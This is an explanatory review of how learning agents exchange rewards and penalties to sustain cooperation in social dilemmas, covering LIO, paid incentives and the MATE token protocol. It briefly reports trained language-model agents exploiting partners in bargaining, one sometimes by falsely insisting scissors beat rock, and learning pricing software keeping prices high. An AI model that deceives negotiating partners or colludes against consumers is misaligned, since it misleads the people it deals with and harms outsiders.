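# Why cooperation built on incentives breaks down among learning agents, and whether penalising non-reciprocators stabilises it

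## Social dilemmas, learning agents and payments between them

In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. Fishing fleets that share a stock of fish face this dilemma, as do computer programs that share a server, road or power grid. Researchers study the software version through multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Agents with separate goals often learn not to cooperate. One remedy is to let them give each other rewards. A further proposal also lets them take reward away from an agent that benefits from the others' cooperation and gives nothing back.

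### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard model of a social dilemma has two players. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect, which means to take the selfish action. A player's payoff depends on both choices:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = −1 | S = −3 |
| Defect | T = 0 | P = −2 |

The payoffs come from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), and much of the later work on payments between agents uses the same values. No payoff is above zero, so a player does well by keeping its losses small.

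Two motives favour defection. Greed (T > R) applies if the other player cooperates, because defecting then brings 0 instead of −1. Fear (P > S) applies if the other player defects, because defecting then brings −2 instead of −3. Either way, defecting raises a player's own payoff by one point and lowers the other player's by two, so their joint payoff falls from −2 if both cooperate to −3 if one defects and −4 if both do.

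Any game in which T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the exact payoffs do not change its strategic character. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) relies on this when it lets the payoffs drift during training. Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is driven by both greed and fear, but in Chicken it is driven only by greed, and in the Stag Hunt only by fear. A payment that removes the motive of greed may therefore not remove fear.

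In a single round, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. When the game repeats without a known last round, a player can make its next move depend on the other's previous move, so many equilibria exist, some of them cooperative. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move, sustains one of the cooperative equilibria.

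### How naive learners come to defect

A reinforcement-learning agent repeatedly observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each situation, and training adjusts the policy so that actions which brought more reward than expected become more likely. The aim is to maximise the agent's return, which is the sum of its rewards, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γ^k for some discount factor γ below 1. Foerster and colleagues set γ to 0.96 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a reward ten rounds away counts for about two thirds as much as an immediate one.

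A naive learner applies this recipe as though it were alone. Write θ₁ for the adjustable numbers in agent 1's policy, θ₂ for those in its partner's, and V₁ for agent 1's expected return. Each training step is then

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₁

where δ is a small step size. The partner's θ₂ enters as a constant. The learner climbs towards whatever pays best against the partner's present behaviour, and the formula has no term for the fact that the partner is learning too.

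Suppose the partner cooperates with probability q, whatever agent 1 did before. Cooperating then earns agent 1 −3 + 2q on average, and defecting earns −2 + 2q. Defecting earns one point more whatever the value of q, so every update pushes agent 1 towards it. The partner's updates push it the same way, so q falls and each agent loses up to two points a round that it had gained from the other's cooperation. A naive learner can learn to cooperate with a partner that already reciprocates, because defecting then reduces its reward a round later. Two naive learners that start from scratch rarely learn this from each other. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) lists the underlying problem, non-stationarity, among the basic difficulties of the field: whenever one agent improves, the environment changes for all the others.

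The experimental results match the algebra. In 50 training runs by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of naive learners, each with only five adjustable probabilities, finished with an average of −1.98 per round, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection. Large language models also learned to defect, even though they absorb human norms before anyone trains them on a game. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They removed the name of the game from the prompt and relabelled the two actions A and B. Every model began above the mutual-defection payoff and drifted down to it. In a bargaining game where each player had private information about how much the coins were worth to it, the trained agents reported that information honestly and then demanded all the coins.

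This drift is not inevitable, though. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved that a common type of learner, playing a copy of itself and remembering one round, can escape permanent defection if its initial reward estimates are optimistic enough. It learns a strategy known as Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects otherwise. For Pavlov to hold, γ must exceed (T − R)/(R − P). With the payoffs in the table that ratio equals 1, and γ is always below 1, so the guarantee does not cover this version of the game. This is because Pavlov answers a defection with a single round of mutual defection, and the point the defector loses in that round, slightly discounted, is worth less than the point it gained.

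### Coin, Harvest and Cleanup

In real dilemmas, cooperation is seldom a single action, so researchers also use small video games on a grid, where cooperation is a pattern of behaviour that agents have to discover.

In Coin, a red agent and a blue agent chase coins that appear one at a time, each in a random place and randomly coloured red or blue. An agent gains 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. If both agents take only their own colour, their combined score rises by 1 point per coin. Naive learners collect coins of either colour, and their combined score doesn't rise on average because half the coins take 2 points from the other agent. *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) added a four-agent version, in which three out of four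 coins belong to another agent. Agents that collect every colour in that version lose half a point per coin as a group, and naive learners did worse than agents moving at random.

Harvest is a game about restraint in which agents earn +1 for each apple they pick, and apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby. In one common parameter setting, the chance of regrowth per step is 5% with three or more apples close by, 0.5% with one, and zero with none, so a stripped patch stays bare until the episode ends. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the game with twelve naive learners. For about 900 episodes, the agents got better at finding apples and the stock stayed healthy. They then became so good at it that they depleted the stock, and at the low point they gathered less than half as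 many apples per episode as they had when moving at random.

Agents in Harvest can also fire a beam at one another. The beam removes its target from the game for 25 steps, but it takes no reward from the target and gives none to the shooter. Perolat and colleagues found that agents ignored the beam at first and began using it once apples were scarce. As the shooting spread, fewer agents were picking apples at any one time, so the harvest recovered to slightly above its starting level. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned to harvest much less sustainably.

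Cleanup instead requires somebody to do unrewarded work. Apples grow in a field, but waste builds up in a separate river and slows their growth until it stops. Each episode starts with waste just above the level that stops growth, so nobody eats until somebody leaves the field to clean the river. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) ran both Cleanup and Harvest with five agents, and naive learners failed to reach good outcomes in either.

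In all of these games the usual yardstick is efficiency, the sum of all agents' rewards from the environment.

### Payments between agents

In peer incentivisation, learning agents send each other positive or negative rewards, and each agent trains on the sum of these and its reward from the environment. The added rewards can remove greed and fear from the game as the learners experience it, even though its rules stay the same. In the best-known scheme, Learning to Incentivize Others, each agent learns how much reward to give its peers.

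Evolutionary game theorists normally assume that rewarding or punishing another agent reduces the sender's own payoff. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) models an agent that gives up ε of its own payoff to raise or lower another's by δ. A reward increases their combined payoff when δ exceeds ε, while a punishment always decreases it because both agents lose. Many schemes for learning agents, by contrast, deduct nothing from the sender. Phan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own scheme, in which payments create reward that the environment did not supply. Results from such schemes cannot show that agents would be willing to give up their own reward for enforcement.

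Keeping agents cooperating is also a stronger result than getting them to cooperate once. Cooperation is stable if its total benefit does not decline as the agents keep learning or when conditions change. In this literature, social pressure means competition among many agents for a scarce resource, not persuasion or conformity. Phan and colleagues create it in Harvest by putting twelve agents instead of six on the same field with the same initial apples. A disturbance is a departure from the conditions a scheme assumes, such as an agent that breaks the protocol or a message that never arrives. Altmann and colleagues also consider a change in the environment's rewards, which might come from a worn sensor, a shift in market demand or a human evaluator who starts to grade differently.

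### What "punishment" can mean

Three quite different acts go by the name of punishment in these studies.

An agent can punish a defector by defecting in return. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this takes two points from the opponent and earns the punisher one in that round. The punisher is worse off later if the two get stuck defecting against each other.

Some environments let one agent temporarily remove another from play, as the beam does in the original Harvest game. The target loses the apples it would have picked but receives no negative reward. The shooter may also benefit from having one fewer competitor, so a rise in tagging is weak evidence that agents are punishing those that take too many apples.

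An agent can also impose a penalty, a negative reward that the opponent learns from directly. Hughes and colleagues replaced the time-out beam with such a penalty in both Harvest and Cleanup. The target loses 50 points, the value of fifty apples, and the shooter loses 1. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) uses the same penalty in HarvestPatch, a variant of Harvest. The naive learners that failed in Hughes and colleagues' experiments had this beam throughout, but having it was not enough to make them use it well.

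### The case for penalties

*Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2022) proposed MATE, a protocol in which agents exchange tokens of fixed size and can respond to a token with a negative one. In the extended version, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that cooperation between learning agents needs penalties. Most peer-incentivisation schemes let agents send only positive rewards, so agents cannot penalise a peer that benefits from others' cooperation without returning it. The result is what Phan and colleagues call "naive cooperation", which exploitation can easily destabilise. Their remedy is reciprocity at the level of rewards, where agents must be able to penalise as well as reward each other.

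Defecting in return needs no added mechanism, but Phan and colleagues argue that it works more slowly than a penalty. A learning agent changes its behaviour over many rounds of training, whereas a penalty takes effect in the same time step as the offence. Tit-for-tat also requires an agent to see what the others did and to know which actions count as defection. That is trivial in the Prisoner's Dilemma but hard in a game like Harvest, where picking an apple is harmless in one spot and ruinous in another.

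They also think the field has relied on the wrong test environments. They say most experiments use environments such as Harvest and Cleanup, where defection never causes a particular agent to receive a negative reward, so reward-only schemes look better than they should. This criticism is fair for the time-out version of Harvest, but it overlooks the versions with fines.

Cooperation based only on rewards may well be fragile, but penalties might not stabilise it, or might do so only if agents punish the right targets. Designers have not settled how agents should learn to choose those targets. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) finds that some existing designs simply add a "punish" action to the agents' list of moves, while others rely on extra mechanisms such as a reputation system or assume that punishing benefits the punisher.

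### Separately owned agents

If one company owned every agent, it could train them all on their joint reward, which would remove much of the difficulty of getting them to cooperate. Separate owners cannot do this. Piche and colleagues describe a case from 2025 in which crawlers collecting training data for language models competed to download from small code-hosting websites and knocked some of them offline. Each operator wanted the code, and presumably none wanted the sites to go down. Software firms are building standard channels for agents of different organisations to deal with one another, but most developers still train their agents as if everything around them stayed fixed.

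Training an agent to be generous does not solve this either. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model to bargain against GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger OpenAI model running at low reasoning effort. After roughly 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock.

People outside the group may also be better off if cooperation fails. Bertrand and colleagues study the Prisoner's Dilemma because it resembles price competition, where "cooperating" means keeping prices high. They cite evidence from German petrol stations, where learning-based pricing software spread after 2017. Profit margins rose only where several competitors had adopted it.

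## Cooperation bought with rewards alone

Penalties are worth adding only if rewards alone cannot sustain cooperation. Rewards did sustain it, or came close, in several experiments, and there is a proof that they will in one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The strongest of these results assume that giving a reward lowers the giver's own payoff little or not at all.

### Gifting

The simplest way to let agents reward each other is to add a "give" action. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this in Harvest with ten agents. Each agent had one beam that removed another agent from play and a second that split a reward of 1 equally among the agents it reached. Lupu and Precup compared three rules for funding the gifts. Under zero-sum gifting, the giver loses as much as it gives. Under a fixed budget, each agent starts the episode with 40 points that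 it can only give away. Under a replenishable budget, each agent earns one of these points for every two apples it picks.

Agents without gifts and agents with either kind of gift budget went through the same collapse of the apple stock that Perolat and colleagues had found, roughly from episode 1,500 to episode 3,500 of training. Only the zero-sum rule, which subtracts each gift from the giver's own reward, prevented the collapse. Under that rule the harvest dipped only slightly and peaked around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

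Generosity explains only part of this. Early in training, agents pick many actions at random, so zero-sum agents often fired the gift beam by accident and lost a point if another agent was in range. Lupu and Precup think this taught them to shoot anyone in front of them, so they were already good shots when apples ran short. With both beams switched off, all the groups eventually overharvested, but the zero-sum agents took longer to do so, which suggests that gifts had encouraged some restraint.

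Under all three rules, agents had almost stopped giving by the end of training. An agent does best if it accepts gifts and makes none. Agents also had no way to tell one another apart, so they could not single out those that never gave. Lupu and Precup suggest that lasting generosity would require a way to identify such cheaters.

### Learning to Incentivize Others

An agent that treats giving as an ordinary action loses reward as soon as it gives, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after training on the gift, often many episodes later. A standard learning algorithm measures an action's effects only within the same episode, so it counts the loss from giving but not the benefit.

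Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, designed Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO) to avoid this. A LIO agent has a policy and a separate incentive function. The policy chooses moves in the game and trains on the reward from the environment plus whatever the other agents give. The incentive function is a neural network that takes in the agent's observation and all the other agents' latest actions, and outputs a reward for each of them. These rewards range from zero to a fixed maximum, which is 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in the other games, so an agent cannot take reward away from anyone. Recipients cannot refuse the rewards they are given.

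Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and give each other rewards.
2. Each agent updates its policy, using its total reward.
3. The agents play another episode with their updated policies.
4. Each agent looks at its own environmental reward in the new episode and adjusts its incentive function to increase it.

The last step relies on the chain rule. Write η for the adjustable numbers in the giver's incentive function, θ for those in a recipient's policy, and V for the giver's expected return from the environment. Then

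∂V/∂η = (∂θ/∂η) · (∂V/∂θ)

with one such term for each recipient. The factor ∂θ/∂η measures how a slightly different reward would have changed what the recipient learned. The factor ∂V/∂θ measures how that change in the recipient affects the giver.

To calculate ∂θ/∂η, the giver has to know the recipient's policy and how it updates, which is a demanding requirement when the agents have separate owners. Yang and colleagues also built a version in which each agent estimates the others' policies from their behaviour. This version learned more slowly but still succeeded in Escape Room, a game described below. However, it required each agent to know the others' observations and rewards.

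To discourage wasteful giving, the incentive function's objective subtracts the total reward the agent has given, multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient was 0.0001 in Cleanup and zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If it is too large, agents stop giving before any of them has learned what gifts can achieve. Giving does not reduce the reward on which the agent trains its policy, the part that chooses its actions in the game.

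Yang and colleagues tested LIO in Escape Room, a game they designed. In the two-agent version, one agent can earn 10 points by leaving through a door, but only while the other holds a lever. An agent loses 1 point for any other move. The agent holding the lever therefore loses a point when the other earns 10, so the best possible total is 9. In the three-agent version, two agents must hold the lever, so the best total is 8.

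Across 20 training runs, LIO agents came close to the maximum total in both versions of the game. Naive learners finished with a negative total because they stood still or went to the closed door. Learners with an ordinary "give" action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs. LIO's advantage over them suggests that it helps to account for how the recipient learns.

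LIO also did well in a small version of Cleanup. One agent learned to clean the river while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner, and together they gathered almost as much as agents trained centrally on their joint reward. This result is less convincing than the one from Escape Room. *D3C* (2020), which proposes a rival scheme, points out that apples grew back quickly in this version and that agents could face only one way. Independent learners without incentives did well in this version too, contrary to what Yang and colleagues had reported.

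### The proof for the Prisoner's Dilemma

Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in a simplified Prisoner's Dilemma, where each agent cooperates with some probability and remembers nothing. The payoffs are those used above (R = −1, T = 0, S = −3, P = −2).

Let agent 1 give η_C when agent 2 cooperates and η_D when it defects. Without these rewards, agent 2 gains one point by defecting, whatever agent 1 does. With them, its advantage from cooperating is

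η_C − η_D − 1

and each training step changes its probability of cooperating in proportion to this number.

Agent 1 always gains two points when agent 2 cooperates. A higher η_C makes agent 2 more cooperative and a higher η_D makes it less so, so every update raises η_C and lowers η_D by the same fixed amount. The gap between them eventually exceeds 1. This removes both greed and fear, and agent 2 becomes steadily more cooperative. Agent 2 does the same to agent 1.

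Only the gap between the incentives for cooperating and defecting matters, so a reward of 1.5 for cooperating has the same effect on agent 2 as a penalty of 1.5 for defecting. The algebra allows η_D, the incentive for defecting, to be negative, which would make it a penalty. The trained agents could not give penalties, but rewards of up to 3 let them create a large enough gap. Pairs of them reached a joint payoff near −2 per round, the value for mutual cooperation.

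The result changed when Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with a naive learner. The naive learner cooperated, the LIO agent defected, and their joint payoff from the game was near −3. The LIO agent had learned to reward its partner for being exploited, at no loss to itself. Mutual cooperation thus depended on each agent being able to reward the other.

### When givers have to pay

In the proof, agent 1 raises the rewards it gives without limit because they don't reduce its own payoff. *On Learning Stable Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Paid Incentives* (Sun, Pieroth and colleagues, 2022) changes that one assumption by subtracting whatever an agent gives from its own payoff. An agent can give at most T − S, which is 3 with these payoffs.

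Payments for defecting fall to zero after a finite number of updates, so η_C is the only one left to follow. Sun and colleagues analyse the symmetric case, where both agents start with the same payments and the same probability of cooperating, θ, and so remain identical throughout. Each update changes η_C in proportion to

(α/(1 − γ)) · [(T − P) + θ(R + P − T − S)] − θ

Here α is the step size with which the agents update their policies, and γ is the discount factor. Each extra point of reward offered raises the partner's probability of cooperating by α/(1 − γ), and the square bracket is the value of the partner's cooperation to the giver. The θ at the end is the giver's loss from offering the reward. The giver hands over the reward each time its partner cooperates, so it loses most when the partner cooperates reliably.

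When the partner always cooperates, θ equals 1 and the expression becomes (α/(1 − γ))(R − S) − 1. By the theorem, the agents sustain mutual cooperation if (α/(1 − γ))(R − S) is at least 1. If it is less than 1, their probability of cooperating does not converge to 1. In that case, a giver reduces its rewards once its partner cooperates reliably, because what it saves exceeds what it expects to lose.

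Sun and colleagues work through an example with γ = 0.99. Then 1/(1 − γ) is 100 and R − S is 2, so α must be at least 0.005. They simulated three values:

| α | The update to η_C is proportional to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.8 − θ | Payments and cooperation rise and fall in turn |
| 0.005 | 1 − θ | Full cooperation, with payments steady at 2.5 |
| 0.006 | 1.2 − θ | Full cooperation, with payments at the maximum of 3 |

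With α = 0.004, payments grow when the partner cooperates less than 80% of the time and shrink when it cooperates more. Once payments drop below 1, they no longer cover the gain from defecting, so cooperation declines until payments start growing again. With the two higher values of α, each agent pays as much as it receives, and both end up with the ordinary payoff for mutual cooperation.

A partner that responds slowly to rewards isn't worth rewarding. Whether cooperation lasts therefore depends on how fast the agents learn, a setting their designers choose.

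The formula also makes two simplifications that favour cooperation. It assumes that a higher payment makes the partner more cooperative even when the partner already cooperates every time, which is why payments rise to 3 in the last row although they no longer increase cooperation. It also doesn't account for the partner collecting the existing payment more often when it cooperates more often. Including this would replace R − S in the condition with R − S − η_C. Since η_C has to stay at 1 or above to offset the gain from defecting, α would then have to be at least 0.01, twice the published threshold.

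When the condition fails, agents can still cooperate some of the time instead of returning to mutual defection. In one simulation with slightly different payoffs and unequal starting payments, the agents settled at a constant probability of cooperating below 1. The theorem does not cover unequal agents, which Sun and colleagues expect would be more complicated to analyse.

### Unpaid workers and overpaying employers

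Something similar had already happened in Yang and colleagues' experiments. In one version of Escape Room, only one agent could use the door and only the other could pull the lever. The lever-puller ended up with slightly less than it would have earned by staying put, because by the time the payments fell below the cost of moving, it was used to pulling the lever and rarely tried anything else.

Chelărescu (2021) studied this problem in the master's thesis *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The thesis defines an agent as exploited if it earns less, after payments, than an independent learner earns in the same game.

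Chelărescu first cut the prize for leaving the Escape Room from 10 points to 1.1. With the original prize, two independent learners both go to the door and lose a point each, so an unpaid lever-puller is no worse off than either of them. With the smaller prize, they learn to stay put and earn 0. When two LIO agents played this version, one took the whole prize, and the other kept going to the lever at a loss after the payments had stopped.

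Chelărescu then gave the agents an extra action that let them reject incoming rewards, although the sender still lost points for a rejected reward. This ended the exploitation but also the cooperation, and both agents stayed at the start and earned nothing. The test was harsh because a prize of 1.1 and a cost of 1 leave only 0.1 points to share, so a giver gets no help if it offers slightly too little and loses points if it offers slightly too much.

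In Cleanup, one LIO agent earned about +100 and the other about −60, whereas independent learners earned about +5 each. The agent at −60 picked the apples and gave away more reward than it earned from picking. Whenever it tried to give less, the other agent stopped cleaning. A right to reject rewards would not have helped the apple picker, because its losses came from giving them.

The pair's combined score was about +40, against +10 for two independent learners, so this would count as a success if judged only by total reward. These small tests from a student project show that exploitation can happen but don't measure how common it is. They fit the theorem, though: when rewarding others reduces an agent's own reward, agents keep looking for ways to give less, and nothing ensures that they stop at a fair amount.

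### Why rewards become expensive when they work

The sociologist Pamela Oliver explained the underlying difficulty in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (1980). She starts from the point that a reward for cooperating and an equally large penalty for defecting give a person the same incentive to cooperate, but are very different for whoever provides them.

Suppose that k members of a group of n cooperate and that each reward or penalty takes M units to deliver. Rewarding every cooperator takes M·k units, and penalising every defector takes M·(n − k). Penalties therefore take fewer units than rewards if more than half the members cooperate, and more if fewer than half do. In a group with 95 cooperators and 5 defectors, and with M equal to 1, rewarding takes 95 units and penalising takes 5. If all 100 members cooperate, rewards take 100 units and penalties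 take none, apart from what is needed to keep the threat credible.

Oliver's examples follow this pattern. A charity needs only a few large donors and can afford to thank them in a newspaper advertisement. A strike needs nearly all workers to take part, and strikers have often relied on threats against the few who keep working.

The comparison assumes that a reward and a penalty of equal force cost the same to provide, which Oliver says is seldom true. It also ignores that the 95 units go to other members of the group, while a penalty benefits nobody directly. Rewards may be better for the group as a whole, but an agent that has to pay out of its own returns will care mainly about its own costs.

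Oliver also warns that people who are punished may become hostile and retaliate, and that enforcement tends to lapse when nearly everyone cooperates and resume when cooperation slips. Neither rewards nor penalties settle who should provide them. Everyone benefits when somebody else provides the incentives, so each member would prefer to leave the job to others. Economists call this second-order free-riding.

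*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) added an outside planner that could reward or punish two learning agents, with a small penalty for doing so. The planner aimed to maximise the agents' total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned by itself to reward cooperation first and then, once both agents usually cooperated, to punish defection instead. Because defection was by then rare, the amount it handed out per round fell towards zero.

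Baumann and colleagues then switched the planner off and let the agents go on learning:

| | Mutual cooperation with the planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 99.1% | 99.6% |

In the Stag Hunt, nobody gains by abandoning mutual cooperation, so temporary incentives are enough to sustain it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator, so the incentives have to continue. A planner that can punish needs to act only occasionally, whereas one limited to rewards would have to keep rewarding both agents in almost every round.

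Baumann and colleagues also tested a planner that could only move reward from one agent to the other. Mutual cooperation fell to 91.4% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and averaged 69.2% in the Stag Hunt, with very large differences between runs. This planner cannot make mutual cooperation more attractive to both agents, because whatever it gives one it takes from the other.

### What later schemes changed

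Some later work uses rewards in games where they are needed only temporarily. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) studies games with several equilibria, some better for everyone than others. The agents exchange gifts during training, which makes trying the cooperative option less risky and reaching the better equilibrium more likely. This resembles the Stag Hunt result, and gifting offers little help where greed persists.

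Altmann and colleagues found that LIO achieves cooperation under the original payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma but does worse after a simple rescaling, because the rewards it learns to give depend on the size of the payoffs.

Other researchers have tried to stop givers from changing their minds. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025), players promise before the game to pay each other depending on what happens in it. Without further safeguards, a player can exploit the stage at which these promises are made. One safeguard is a vote before play begins, in which any player can cancel all the promises. Another is for players to commit in small steps, so that the original equilibrium is still available if someone deviates along the way.

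Binding agreements have also worked with language models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without any added mechanism, all six defected throughout. The study then compared repeated play, reputations, a mediator that players could let decide for them, and contracts that specified payments for particular actions. Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation.

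In a contract, unlike in LIO, the players agree on the payments in advance, and a giver cannot cut them once its partner has become reliable. Tewolde and colleagues cite Jackson and Wilkie (2005) for the result that payments promised by one side alone do not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But their contracts can also fine a defector by requiring it to compensate the player it has harmed, so they are not limited to rewards.

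## How a penalty changes the payoffs

Three schemes let learning agents penalise each other without prior agreement, unlike the contracts that Tewolde and colleagues tested. In MATE, an agent rejects a token from a partner that has left it worse off. In the penalty game, agents fine each other for particular actions and keep the money. In DRIVE, agents compare what they earn, and the higher earner loses the difference. In theory, each scheme can make cooperation the better choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but each relies on behaviour that an agent's selfish owner might change.

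### The MATE protocol

MATE stands for Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange. After every time step, each agent checks whether its situation has improved. The simpler version of this check subtracts the agent's average past reward from its latest reward. The other version also looks ahead:

improvement = r + γ · V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the latest reward, V(now) is the return the agent predicted before the step, and V(next) is the return it predicts afterwards. Suppose an agent in Harvest picks the last apple in a patch. It gains 1 point, but its predicted return may fall by more than that because no apples will grow back there. The simple check would probably count this as an improvement, while the forward-looking one might not. Both checks count a result of exactly zero as an improvement.

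The agents then exchange tokens in two phases:

1. **Request.** An agent whose situation has improved sends a token worth x to all its neighbours, which in Harvest are the agents it can see. Phan and colleagues compare this to saying thank you.
2. **Response.** Each neighbour repeats the check with the token added to its own reward. If the result is zero or more, it accepts the token and sends back +x. Otherwise it sends back −x, which is the penalty.

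Each agent trains on its environmental reward plus two other terms:

r + (largest request received) + (lowest response received)

Taking the lowest response lets one dissatisfied neighbour override the others. If two neighbours accept a token and a third rejects it, their responses sum to +x, but the lowest is −x. Phan and colleagues chose this rule because they think isolated cases of dissatisfaction can spread and undermine cooperation. The rule also keeps the training reward between r − x and r + 2x, however many neighbours an agent has.

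Phan and colleagues argue that MATE shares four characteristics with tit-for-tat. It is nice, because an agent's first message is always a reward. It retaliates by rejecting tokens. It forgives, because agents keep no record of past penalties. And it is clear, because the protocol is simple and easy to recognise. The match on retaliation is loose, however, because tit-for-tat retaliates against any defection, while a MATE agent can penalise only a neighbour that has just sent it a token.

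### What the tokens do to greed and fear

Altmann and colleagues worked out the payoffs that MATE produces in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both agents cooperate, each receives one token as a request and another as a response. If only one cooperates, the defector is doing well, so it sends a token. The cooperator gains x from this token but responds with a penalty. If both defect, neither sends anything.

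| An agent's situation | Payoff with tokens | x = 1 | x = 1, game payoffs tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | R + 2x | 1 | −1 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | T − x | −1 | −1 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | S + x | −2 | −8 |
| Both defect | P | −2 | −6 |

Greed no longer favours defection if R + 2x is at least T − x, which means that x must be at least (T − R)/3. Fear no longer favours it if S + x is at least P, so x must also be at least P − S. The full condition is therefore

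x ≥ max{P − S, (T − R)/3}

With the payoffs used so far (R = −1, T = 0, S = −3, P = −2), the right-hand side is max{1, 1/3} = 1, which is MATE's default token value. At x = 1, cooperating scores two points more than defecting if the other agent cooperates, and the same if it defects.

The part of the condition about greed is enough to make mutual cooperation rational, because two cooperating agents then have no reason to defect, though Altmann and colleagues describe the whole condition as necessary. The part about fear stops mutual defection from also being a firm equilibrium, which matters for agents that start out defecting.

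In the last column, every payoff in the game triples and the token stays at 1. The token still just covers the threshold for greed, which rises from 1/3 to 1, but it is now too small to cover the threshold for fear, which rises from 1 to 3. Against a defector, an agent now gets −8 by cooperating and −6 by defecting, so mutual defection is an equilibrium again, although the game is still the same dilemma. Altmann and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every payoff would not, in theory, cause this problem, because it leaves the gaps between payoffs unchanged.

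The penalty in the table applies only if the cooperator finds S + x unsatisfactory, so a large token can remove it. A cooperator that expects to earn R will accept any token of at least R − S, which is 2 in the original game, and the defector then gains x instead of losing it. Phan and colleagues warn that an agent with a token much larger than the worst penalty in the environment may learn to "bribe" the others.

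One response is to let the agents set the token themselves. In *MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024), each agent starts its token at 0.1 and adjusts it after each round of training. The adjustment is a tenth of the relative change in the agent's average predicted return, multiplied by the size of the lowest reward the agent has ever received. Agents then agree on the average of their tokens, since unequal tokens reduced cooperation in Coin. Each agent splits its token into shares and sends them to different neighbours, so the group can calculate the average without any agent revealing its own token. The method can follow a rise in the scale of rewards more easily than a fall, because the lowest recorded reward doesn't change when payoffs shrink.

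The payoff table also assumes that agents pass the improvement check when both cooperate and fail it when both defect, but the check's definition does not guarantee this. Agents learn their predictions from rewards that include tokens, but decide whether to send a request based on the environmental reward alone. An agent that had fully adjusted to receiving R + 2x in every round would find R below its prediction and send no token. An agent that had fully adjusted to P would pass the check with a result of zero. The table therefore best describes MATE while predictions lag behind behaviour, as they often do during training, and simulations are needed to show whether that is enough to stabilise cooperation.

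### How much of this is due to the penalty

Altmann and colleagues' table combines the effects of rewards and penalties. Some arithmetic on its entries separates them:

| Tokens in use | Both cooperate | Exploiting a cooperator | Greed is covered once x reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests only | R + x | T | T − R |
| Requests and rewards for accepting | R + 2x | T | (T − R)/2 |
| Requests and penalties for rejecting | R + x | T − x | (T − R)/2 |
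| All three | R + 2x | T − x | (T − R)/3 |

A penalty and an accepting reward of the same size are equally effective against greed, as in Yang and colleagues' proof for LIO.

The penalty does not reduce fear, because an agent that fears exploitation compares S + x with P, and neither includes the penalty. The token that the defector sends does help, by compensating the cooperator for part of its loss. The threshold for fear is P − S in all four rows.

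This makes the penalty unnecessary for the standard payoffs, because offsetting fear requires a token of 1, and at that size requests alone already offset greed. The penalty widens the advantage of cooperating with a cooperator from one point to two, which may speed up learning, but the agents still need the same token. Compared with a version that has requests and accepting rewards, the penalty lowers the required token only if T − R is more than twice P − S. Chicken meets this condition because it involves greed without fear. In the Stag Hunt, which involves fear without greed, the penalty does not lower the required token.

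The payoff table for the Prisoner's Dilemma gives little support to Phan and colleagues' argument that stable cooperation needs penalties. It does not refute the argument, because they are mainly concerned with larger games and with partners that do not reciprocate.

### Escaping the penalty by staying silent

In MATE, a penalty can only be a response to a request. A defector that sends no requests keeps the full T.

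An agent that follows the protocol when it cooperates but stays silent when it defects compares R + 2x with T, so the threshold for greed rises from (T − R)/3 back to (T − R)/2, its value without penalties. The victim is also worse off, because it no longer receives the defector's token. It gets S instead of S + x, and S is below P however large the token is, so its fear returns in full.

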